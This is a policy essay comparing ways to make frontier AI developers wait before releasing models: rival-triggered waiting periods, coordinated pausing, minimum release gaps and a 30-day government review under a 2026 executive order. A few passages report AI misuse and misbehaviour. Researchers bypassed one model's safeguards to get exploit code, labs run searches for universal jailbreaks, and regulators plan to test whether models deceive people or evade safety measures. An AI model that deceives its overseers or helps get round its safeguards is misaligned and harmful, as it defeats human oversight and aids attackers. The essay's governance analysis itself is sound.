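Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on with weak ones, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

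Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced version 3.0. It said it had been able to introduce its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons on its own and at a reasonable cost, but that some of the stronger safeguards it had planned might be impossible without help from others. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its tests were often ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high.

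According to the essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken a promise, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth much. The essay also asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the company had always been able to revise its policy. Earlier versions had included a warning that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A critic commenting on the post on the forum LessWrong answered that Anthropic could have written a conditional promise from the start if it had meant one, and called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive".

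The critic has the stronger argument. To escape an unconditional promise, a company has to change the text publicly and defend the change, as Anthropic did in February, whereas to escape a conditional one it only has to conclude that the conditions no longer hold. Still, the employee's point shows that the old promise was weaker than many had assumed, and Anthropic was at least open about the change before it needed to rely on it.

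### Do OpenAI's checks amount to a review window?

OpenAI's checks give outsiders no time to examine a model, so they are not a review window. OpenAI would examine the rival's system and safeguards, often with little more than public information, and then decide for itself whether an adjustment is justified. The Safety Advisory Group may ask independent experts for an opinion but does not have to, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The checks have no minimum length. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge an adjustment but need not announce it in advance, so outsiders might first hear of it on the day it takes effect.

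OpenAI can also release a model with its full safeguards while it studies the rival, because the checks only hold back releases that depend on weaker ones. If a model's safeguards were not ready, the checks might delay its release by anywhere from a few hours to several weeks.

One provision in Anthropic's policy looks more like a review window. When a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, at least one outside reviewer must see the fuller version. Anthropic asks the reviewer to publish comments within 30 days of receiving it. The reviewer cannot block anything, and the policy does not bar release during the 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to work towards having reviewers finish before the board and the Trust consider the report.

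### A clause that would make a developer wait

The smallest useful edit to OpenAI's clause would be a fifth check: 30 days must pass between the public acknowledgement and any loosening of safeguards. Outsiders could use that time to dispute OpenAI's account of its rival. But OpenAI could still release a fully safeguarded model on the first day, so this would not yet be a rival-triggered wait. For that, the framework would need a sentence about release, such as:

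> If another developer announces a system at a High or Critical threshold that none of our generally released systems has reached, we will not put a system at that threshold on general release until 30 days after the first such announcement.

The 30 days are only an example. The sentence uses thresholds that OpenAI already applies to its own models, so someone would have to decide whether the rival's claim meets OpenAI's definition, but not how similar the two models are. Limited release would still be possible, which matters if defenders need the model first. The wait would apply only to thresholds that are new to OpenAI's customers, because otherwise every competitor's launch could restart it.

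The drawback of that last restriction is that two thresholds for each kind of capability are very coarse, so a model can improve a great deal without crossing one. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High in cybersecurity. If OpenAI already had another High model on general release, the Mythos announcement would not have delayed GPT-5.5, however large the improvement. A finer threshold, such as finishing AISI's 32-step simulated attack, would cover more cases but need frequent updates.

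Astra shows how the wording of an announcement can affect when a waiting period ends. Suppose OpenAI's competitors had all adopted the same sentence and had not yet released a Critical cyber model. OpenAI said on 7 August that Astra *might* be Critical, and on 1 September that it was. Its competitors would have had to wait until 6 September if the first statement counted, or until 1 October if only the second did.

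A short addition to Anthropic's policy might be enough to create a waiting period. Its promise to delay while it leads expires once it no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a rival's announcement can free it to proceed at once. Adding "and at least 30 days have passed since the announcement that ended it" to that condition would make Anthropic wait at least 30 days after the announcement. This would only matter if Anthropic was already holding back a highly capable model whose safety it could not yet demonstrate, but another month of work could be valuable in that case.

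The best argument for such clauses is that outsiders can check a date. A journalist can count 30 days from an announcement, but nobody outside OpenAI can easily tell whether it has "rigorously" confirmed something. A fixed wait would also give the company time for its own checks when it had most reason to hurry them. OpenAI says it wants to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", and a minimum wait would serve that aim better than checks it could finish in a day.

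Developers would probably object that a wait would make careful companies lose ground to careless ones. Anthropic already gives this reason for making its promises conditional. Being careful takes resources even without a wait. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models, and a rival that skips such monitoring saves that computing power. Rodriguez argues that pauses will set companies back further as AI takes over more of the research. A month's pause now puts a company about a month behind, but the same pause could put it several months behind a competitor that had fully automated its research.

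That argument is much stronger against a pause in development than against a wait before general release. During the 30 days, OpenAI could keep training and use the new model in its own research. It would lose sales, and eventually some of the research those sales pay for, but not a month of technical progress. Whether a company should be free to use a new model internally during a wait is a separate question. The 14-day wait that Anthropic announced in November 2026 covers internal use, not release.

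Developers could reduce the commercial cost by making the clause take effect only when their main competitors adopt it too. But then a single company could prevent the wait by refusing, just as one careless rival can free Anthropic from its promise to match the careful ones. If the clause took effect anyway, a company that hadn't signed could announce a capability before it had a product ready, to delay the companies that had. Requiring an independent test result before the waiting period starts would make that harder.

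The objection remains strongest when the first company to release is careless. Its model would be on the market for 30 days whatever the others did, and customers who wanted the new capability would have to use it or go without. This could be worse for safety than letting a more careful company compete. Limited release would help the defenders of critical software, but most other customers would still have only the careless company's product.

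## Coordinated pausing: one developer's test result stops the others

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when one developer finds a dangerous capability, it and its rivals all have to stop. A waiting clause in one company's policy, by contrast, binds only that company. No group of developers appears to have adopted the scheme.

### The five steps

The scheme relies on tests for dangerous capabilities. A model "fails" such a test by succeeding at something harmful, so a model that completes a simulated cyberattack has failed. The legal researcher Nicholas Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists five steps:

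1. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers hear of the failure. They too stop developing and deploying similar models and hold back related research.
4. Researchers study the capability, and developers put adequate precautions in place.
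5. Developers resume work only once they reach certain safety thresholds.

The pause might last a few days if good safeguards already exist, or years if nobody can find any. It covers more than a 30-day bar on release, because developers have to stop building similar models as well as selling them. They also hold back research, which makes it harder for anyone outside the scheme to copy the capability.

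According to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Anthropic has said that a credible pause requires deciding what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Under coordinated pausing, a failed test triggers the pause. Somebody still has to set the safety thresholds for lifting it, and who adjudicates depends on how developers organise the scheme.

### Four versions

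Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise it.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who hears of a failure | What a developer risks by refusing to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer, or a tester it chooses | Whoever the developer tells | Public criticism |
| Pausing agreement | An outside tester that the developer hires | The other companies that signed | Penalties under the contract |
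| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all the developers | The auditor, which notifies the others | Breach of its contract with the auditor |
| Legal requirement | Whoever the law names | Whoever the law names, probably a regulator | Legal penalties |

Under voluntary pausing, each developer decides for itself whether to stop, and the public can press it to stop only if they know about the failed test. Public pressure has a poor record. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking all labs to pause large training runs for six months. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused, as Felstead points out. A specific failed test might embarrass a company more than a general warning did, but a company that expects embarrassment also has a reason to keep the result quiet.

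A pausing agreement is a contract between competitors. This seems closer to what Anthropic has in mind, since it said in 2026 that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Response to Coordinated pausing*, a forum post, doubts that contractual penalties would work, because companies have few business reasons to enforce them. It predicts that companies would argue about the terms and then quietly drop the penalties. The post also warns that if a developer deploys a dangerous model privately, by selling it to one large client under a confidential deal, neither the public nor the other signatories may find out.

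With a mutual auditor, each developer signs its own contract with the same outside body, which runs the same tests on all their frontier models. If a model fails, the auditor tells its developer to pause and notifies the others. The developers don't have to show each other their unreleased models.

*Response to Coordinated pausing* is most sceptical of this version. It argues that auditing is profitable, so several firms will enter the market, and developers will look for one that is respectable but lenient. Two auditors would have to agree on when to call a pause, and each could attract clients by being less strict. This objection has become more pressing since then, because *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) advocates an ecosystem of private auditors, for-profit and non-profit, with deep access to non-public information. That could make each company's safety claims more reliable but a single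 auditor less likely. The post also warns that developers would sue an auditor for profits lost during a pause, though its author admits having no legal expertise. Developers could probably waive most such claims in the contract, but it is hard to see what short of a law would stop them from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

Only a legal requirement can bind a developer that refuses to join a coordinated pause, and only where the law applies. Antitrust risk is greatest when competitors formally agree to pause and disappears if the law requires the pause.

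Alaga and Schuett concluded that coordinated pausing is promising but faces practical and legal obstacles, especially antitrust law. They describe the voluntary and contractual versions as steps towards something more durable, and the forum post does too. This seems right for the contractual version, which would at least force developers to write down their thresholds, but voluntary pausing adds little to what any company can already do.

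### What already exists

Part of the third step is in place. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. One of the three categories of information they share is "capabilities of concern", which includes offensive hacking, help with biological or chemical weapons, and a model's ability to act on its own. Anthropic could therefore have used this channel to tell OpenAI about Mythos Preview before the public announcement, but whether it did is not public.

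Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety purposes, such as improving their tests and safeguards. The agreement has no published duty to pause, and adding one could damage it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing loses its value quickly if participants fear penalties, legal liability or competitive disadvantage. A developer that knew its report would stop its work for months might share less. xAI and the Chinese developers are not among the six members, although the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes plans to try sharing with other frontier companies.

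*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) identifies a more basic problem, which is that no developer knows how the others would behave once one of their internal danger thresholds was crossed. The paper recommends that labs, infrastructure operators and regulators tell each other their plans in advance. This would be much easier to arrange than a pausing agreement. If OpenAI told Anthropic, "When you report a capability like this, we will test our own models within a week and delay any that have it," Anthropic would know what a warning was likely to achieve, although OpenAI could still change its mind.

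### A failed test or a public announcement?

Everyone can see an announcement, but the company writes it and can describe a capability vaguely or exaggerate it to impress investors. Outsiders who cannot try the model may be unable to check the claim.

OpenAI's charter shows how hard it is to act on a vague trigger. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." But as Felstead notes, it doesn't explain which projects would qualify or how close is close enough. OpenAI could therefore deny indefinitely that any rival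 had met the condition.

If an announcement forces rivals to wait, companies may make some announcements just to delay them. Suppose a 30-day rule is in force and Lab A learns that Lab B will launch a model on 10 June. Lab A announces a similar capability on 9 June, which it can do with a blog post, and B cannot launch until 9 July. If A then announces a further capability on 8 July and the 30 days restart, B has to wait until 7 August. Besides requiring an independent test before the wait begins, the rule could allow only one wait per capability, or make the announcing company wait as well.

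Coordinated pausing discourages developers from using a pause to stall their rivals, because a developer can only stop the others by reporting that its own model failed, and then it has to stop its own work. A company whose existing model sells well might still benefit from stalling, since a general pause would hurt it less than it would hurt a challenger about to launch. A company could even train a small specialised hacking model to fail the test, and would lose little by doing so unless the rule on similar models also stopped its main product.

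A test result is more exact than a blog post, but it depends partly on luck. Suppose a model fails the test if it completes AISI's 32-step simulated attack at least once in ten attempts. A model that completes the attack in one attempt in ten on average would still pass about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). With 30 attempts, that falls to about 4 per cent. The developers therefore have to agree on the task, the number of attempts, and how much help the model gets from tools and prompts.

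Coordinated pausing requires developers to disclose test results they would rather keep private. Because a failed test halts a developer's own work, the developer has an incentive to find too little, whereas a rule triggered by announcements encourages it to claim too much. A developer that ran its own tests could make a half-hearted attempt to bring out the dangerous ability and report that the model had passed, which is a good reason to have an outsider run them.

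In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic showed that rivals can test each other's models when each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's. But these were models the public could already use, as Felstead points out, and a pause before release requires tests on models that nobody outside the company has seen.

Despite these difficulties, a test result can start a waiting period much earlier than a public announcement can. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic announced it on 7 April, so a test-based rule could have alerted OpenAI in March or even earlier.

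### Which models are similar enough to stop?

Under the scheme, developers stop work on "similar" models after one model fails a test, but there is no accepted measure of similarity. *Response to Coordinated pausing* calls the lack of a measure probably the largest bottleneck apart from the tests themselves.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a set of commitments that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can sign. It defines a similar model as one assumed to have "materially similar capabilities, propensities, and affordances". Propensities are what a model tends to do, and affordances are roughly the tools and access it has. Each company makes the comparison using the public or private information it has.

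This definition would be harder to apply to a pause. The Code lets a company skip publishing some safety summaries if its models count as similarly safe to an accepted one, or safer, so the company benefits from finding similarities. Coordinated pausing would reward it for finding differences instead, and with modern models it could always find some. The Code does usefully compare single versions of a model. GPT-5.4-Cyber and the ordinary version of GPT-5.4 differed mainly in what they refused to do, and a rule might reasonably stop only one of them.

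The obvious way to measure similarity is to give the second model the test that the first one failed. If the second model also fails, step two already requires its developer to pause, so the notification would only have prompted the test. That is still of some use, since the developer might not have thought to look for the capability, but it doesn't help with a model that is still in training and has no final score.

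Computing power is easier to measure early, so a rule could cover every model trained with at least as much as the one that failed. But models trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in hacking skill, depending on the data and the later training, so this rule would stop some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones trained with less. It might work best as a default pause that a developer could lift for its own model by having an outside tester confirm that the model lacks the capability.

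Developers can disagree about what the results of a shared test show. GPT-5.5 tied with the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's 32-step attack, but a newer version of Mythos Preview did better. OpenAI could have cited a government test to argue that its model was clearly weaker, and Anthropic could have done the same to argue that the two were equivalent.

On a plain reading of the scheme, a rival that already has the capability would also have to wait, since its model is the most similar of all. If that model is unreleased, this makes sense because the danger is the same whichever company found it first. The rival might not wait long, as it could already have safeguards that meet the thresholds for resuming.

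If the rival's model is already on sale, pausing "deployment" might mean withdrawing it from customers. That would be disruptive but possible for a closed model, and useless for an open-weight one, which people have already downloaded. A fixed wait triggered by an announcement would make even less sense, because customers can already use the capability and delaying the same company's next model for 30 days would prevent little new harm.

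### A minimum gap between releases

The forum post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes a simpler idea, a minimum gap between a developer's own frontier releases. The gap starts at two weeks and grows by two weeks each time. The proposal is modeled on nuclear arms control, where the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) accepted limits in stages. The New START treaty, for example, gave both countries seven years to meet its central limits.

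The post doesn't make entirely clear whether the two weeks are the whole gap or an addition to the usual one. It says frontier releases come roughly every four to six weeks. A developer that releases every five weeks would normally complete six gaps in 30 weeks. If two weeks is the whole minimum, the first two gaps wouldn't delay the developer, because two and four weeks are both shorter than five. The next four would last six, eight, ten and twelve weeks, for a total of 46 weeks across all six gaps. If the extra weeks are added to the usual five, the total would be 72 weeks.

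Release dates are public, so journalists and outside trackers could check compliance. No developer would have to disclose test results or decide whether a rival's model was similar to its own. An announcement could not delay anyone's next release, because each developer's waiting period starts at its own last release. If a company outside the agreement pulled ahead, the participants could shorten the gaps between releases again without having to restart halted work.

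The post also suggests that Chinese developers might agree, since a few weeks matter less to a company that is already months behind. It is plausible that they would lose little, but the post offers no evidence that any of them is interested. The two AI company heads it cites as open to a coordinated slowdown, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, both run Western labs.

The proposal ignores how dangerous a model is. A harmless model would have to wait if its developer had released another recently, while a dangerous one could come out at once if its developer had not released anything for long enough. Developers could save up improvements and release them in larger jumps, which would give everyone else less chance to adapt gradually. They could also split an advance into several "minor" updates, which don't count. Someone would therefore still have to set a capability or computing threshold for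 a frontier release. The comparison with arms control is weak here because inspectors can count warheads without such a threshold.

Under the post's suggestion, a developer would use the extra time for outside testing and published summaries of a model's risks, but it could instead spend that time training the next model. The gap applies only to public releases, so it wouldn't slow internal research.

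### One discovery and two rivals

Suppose Lab A's new model fails a test for dangerous hacking skills a week before its planned release. Lab B is three weeks from release and has only safety testing left to do. Lab C is eight weeks from release and still training. Both labs' models count as similar to A's. Investigators need six weeks to study the capability and agree on safeguards, which all three labs can adopt immediately.

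The table compares the rules. For the minimum gap, we assume that A last released a frontier model twelve weeks ago, B eight weeks ago and C two weeks ago. For the 30-day bar, we assume that A announces the capability on the day of the test.

| Rule | A releases in week | B releases in week | C releases in week |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 30-day bar on rivals' releases | 1 | 4.3 | 8 |
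| 12-week minimum gap | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Coordinated pause, but safety testing continues | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| Coordinated pause, and all work stops | 7 | 9 | 14 |

The 30-day bar delays only B, by nine days. A, whose model caused the concern, can release it after a week. The coordinated pause delays A by five or six weeks, which is a large improvement if A's model is dangerous. But it also delays C by six weeks, even though C's model would not have reached the public until two weeks after the investigation ended. Allowing C to keep training, on condition that it tested the model regularly, would avoid that delay but weaken the scheme's protection against dangers that arise inside a lab.

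B has the most to gain from disputing the pause, and its options depend on the version of the scheme. If pausing is voluntary, A might fix its own model without telling anyone, and B could release in week three without knowing there was a problem. Under a contract, B gets the warning, but it can claim that its model isn't similar and weigh the penalty against several weeks of sales. A mutual auditor could give B's model the same test within days. B could release on schedule if the model passed, and would have little to dispute if it failed. C's unfinished model would need repeated tests. Under a legal requirement, B could go to court. *Response to Coordinated pausing* predicts that companies would do this even against regulators. Suspending the pause for only a few weeks would in effect decide the case, because B could release its model in that time.

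The pause could harm software defenders if "deployment" includes limited release. For those six weeks, A could not share its model with the companies whose software it can break into, the way Anthropic shared Mythos Preview. An exception for vetted defenders would fit the scheme's fourth step, because the pause is meant to allow time for precautions such as repairing flaws.

A fourth developer outside the scheme would cause more trouble. If Lab D released a model with the same capability in week four, the other three would be holding back something that attackers could already buy. They could agree in advance to end the pause in that case, but then they would resume whenever D released, however weak D's safeguards were. A better rule might let A, B and C release then, but only with the strongest safeguards they had ready.

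## Thirty days of government access before release: Executive Order 14409

Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the US government up to 30 days with certain models before release. A law could go further and bind every company in the country, including developers that refuse to join a pause. Yet within a month of signing the voluntary order, the administration had used export controls to shut off two of Anthropic's models and had persuaded OpenAI to postpone a model's general release.

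### What the order covers

The order applies to "covered frontier models", a label that depends only on hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. According to the Federal Register text, officials had 60 days to build a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models meet the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.

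The threshold is secret, so developers can't tell on their own whether they have reached it. The law firm Latham & Watkins tells them to expect to have to ask, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a guide from the law firm Cooley, contrasts the secret threshold with the public criteria in the EU's AI Act.

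The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The order doesn't define these partners, but the developer and the government should choose them together. The 30 days therefore come before limited release, and possibly long before general release. For Mythos Preview, the model that had alarmed officials, the window would have closed before Anthropic's partners got access, several weeks before the public announcement.

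The order allows at most thirty days of government access before release and sets no minimum. It also has no procedure for a problem that officials find on the last day. Under section 3(c), nothing in the order's provisions on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence, permit or preclearance for releasing a model. As written, the review window never bars release, but section 3(c) does not limit the government's existing powers under other laws.

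### From 90 days to 30

The administration already had a way to test models early. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI, the US government's testing centre, access to their models before public release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then, although no statute gave it a permanent legal basis. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to have the power to block them.

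A draft of the order gave the government 90 days. Trump planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell (2026), *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. The version he signed had a 30-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

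The website Tech Jacks Solutions repeats press reports that OpenAI and Anthropic initially pushed for a 14-day window, but the White House has not confirmed this. The website also describes the 90-day review as mandatory. If that is right, making the review voluntary was a bigger concession than shortening it by 60 days, because a developer can refuse a voluntary review of any length.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

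A week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It made Fable 5 generally available with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Three days later, the government directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

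Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the directive, citing export-control laws and threatening civil and criminal penalties. His letter required a licence for each transfer to a foreign national but gave no reason, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a repost of Bloomberg's reporting. Anthropic later learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, getting the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials also worried about a Mythos partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

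Accounts differ on how long this lasted. Fortune (2026) reported two weeks, while the governance researcher De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, counted nineteen days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Days after the directive |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | – |
| 12 June | The government imposes controls, and Anthropic suspends all access | 0 |
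| 26 June | The government allows Mythos 5 for chosen US organisations | 14 |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models | 18 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide | 19 |

The controls lasted 18 days, and Fable 5's customers went without it for 19 days. The figure of "two weeks" is right only for the organisations, more than 100 according to Semafor, that could use Mythos 5 again from 26 June.

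The government acted after release, not through the order's 30-day review. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK's AISI and others had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch. A developer can cooperate with voluntary testing, release its model and still be ordered to suspend access to it a few days later.

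Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. It found that every other model it tried could produce the same exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check the claim. It still trained a new filter, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. It also promised the government early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, but did not commit to a fixed number of days.

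### The gated preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still off the market. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Altman discussed the launch on 24 June with Lutnick, who wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model. Two days later OpenAI released it only to a small group of partners and gave the government their names. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving customers one by one.

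OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company started with a limited preview at the government's request. OpenAI objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The administration then dropped its restrictions, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported, and OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July after a 13-day preview.

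OpenAI agreed to this without being legally required to, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that released first. De Mooy suspects that developers complied because resisting would have been worse for them. Under the executive order, the government would get the model before any trusted partner, but in this preview chosen partners used it while officials continued testing.

A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. This resembles a rival-triggered wait, in that Anthropic's breakthrough led officials to hold back another company's product. But Anthropic's announcement did not start a waiting period. The GPT-5.6 preview began 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so a 30-day wait from that announcement would have ended 50 days before the GPT-5.6 preview began.

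### A finished framework that few people have read

On 3 August the White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by the order's deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials went through the final version with invited companies on 4 August but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

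Most of what outsiders know comes from people at those meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. Various officials, rather than a single office, would share the review. They would keep the models in high-security environments and log who used them.

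Employees' access would also be limited during the 30 days, but Axios does not specify whose employees. They seem more likely to be the government's, in which case the limits would protect the developer's secrets, as the order requires. If they are the developer's own, the window would also restrict internal deployment and could slow research on the next model.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are close to public release. This makes it harder for a developer to start the thirty-day period early with an unfinished model, but it also means that a serious flaw will be found when the developer has a launch date and customers waiting.

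A month later, companies were still unsure how to approach the government, who would review their models and which models counted, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). One source summed up the government's definition of a new frontier model as telling companies that they know when they are making one.

### What the window does to rivals

Each model gets its own window, so a leader's announcement does not hold back a follower. Suppose Lab A finishes a model *L* days before Lab B. The government takes *x* days to review A's model and *y* days to review B's, and each lab waits for its review to end before releasing. A's lead at release is then *L* + *y* − *x* days.

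If both reviews take 30 days, A's lead over B doesn't change. Both products arrive a month later, and B has as much reason to hurry as before. If the government spends 30 days reviewing A's model and 13 reviewing B's, A's ten-day lead becomes a seven-day deficit. Because each review can last up to 30 days, a difference in their lengths can shift the lead by up to 30 days in either direction, which is enough to reverse the order of two close rivals like OpenAI and Anthropic.

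The formula also suggests why Anthropic and OpenAI wanted one process for all developers. In June officials had restricted both companies' models. After the suspension Anthropic asked for rules "applied equally across frontier model developers", and OpenAI hoped for a repeatable process for future releases. If officials did not review the next model from xAI or Meta, that developer would gain a day on Anthropic or OpenAI for each day they spent under review. xAI had agreed to CAISI's tests in May, but Meta was not among the five developers that Tom's Hardware listed as having such agreements. There is also a safety argument for equal treatment, since holding back one company's model does little good if customers can buy an equally dangerous one elsewhere.

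The largest gap is open-weight models, which the framework reportedly excludes. It also explicitly states that it doesn't restrict open models once they are released. For these models, *y* is always zero. A developer near the threshold could avoid review by publishing its model's weights, but it would then be giving away a model it might have sold.

Exempting open-weight models is close to backwards from a safety point of view. Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline within hours, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after release, so a review beforehand is the government's only chance to catch a danger in time. The exemption makes more sense if open models stay several months behind, because officials should already have examined a closed model with similar abilities by the time an open one appears. But they would not have examined the open model's safeguards, which users can often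 remove.

Officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering extending the framework to open models (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). Meta released a new open-weight model within days of the briefings. SmarterX, an AI education company, expects growing pressure to end the exemption if such models keep catching up. Even if the exemption ended, Chinese developers, whose open models are among the strongest, would probably not take part in a voluntary window.

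### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, published a more formal version of the same idea in July 2026. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a standards body that would set public-safety tests for frontier models. Hassabis bases it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that US brokerage firms fund and a federal agency oversees. AI companies would fund the new body, and independent technical experts would run it.

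Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body would test models for hacking and biological threats, and check whether they deceive people or try to bypass safety measures, according to The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years*. The NSA's classified tests cover only hacking.

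Under the compulsory stage, unlike the voluntary one, a model that failed on day 30 could not go on sale until its developer had fixed it, however long that took. The 30 days would be a target for the reviewers, with no guarantee of release at the end.

The Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Altman called Hassabis's plan "thoughtful" and Musk called it a good start for discussion. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts the plan's voluntary start with Amodei's proposed federal agency, which could block a release from the agency's first day. A voluntary start lets reviewers find out whether their tests work before anyone's business depends on them, but a careless developer could opt out during that period.

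Hassabis also said that the system could expand to coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the danger became serious enough. Only this part of his plan could make one company wait because of another's discovery, and he did not specify a number of days. He hoped the body would be working before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

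The White House took a different approach in the accord that Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed on 29 September. Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, according to InfoCity's *Дональд Трамп и главы IT-гигантов США подписали соглашение о контроле над ИИ* (2026). None of these four measures includes a period of review before release, and courts cannot enforce the accord.

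### Bills in Congress

No bill before Congress appears to fix a number of days for review. The closest in subject is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which De Mooy says would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, with a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in training. The AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders about serious incidents, by which time a waiting period could no longer help. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that a third bill, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would move oversight to a civilian-led federal framework.

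All three were still bills in August 2026. They probably had not passed by the end of September, since the White House accord described legislation as something that might eventually be needed. Amodei's statutory wait of 60 to 90 days is also only a proposal.

### Is 30 days long enough?

Thirty days is probably enough to test for risks that testers already know how to measure. CAISI and AISI have test suites ready, and officials cleared GPT-5.6 within 12 days of the start of its preview. Even very large automated tests can finish in 30 days with enough computers. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, to look for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that unlock many kinds of forbidden behaviour. Thirty days is 720 hours, so about 1,000 of these chips could do that work in time. A reviewer without enough chips or staff would need longer,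 but the government could instead hire more people and buy computing time.

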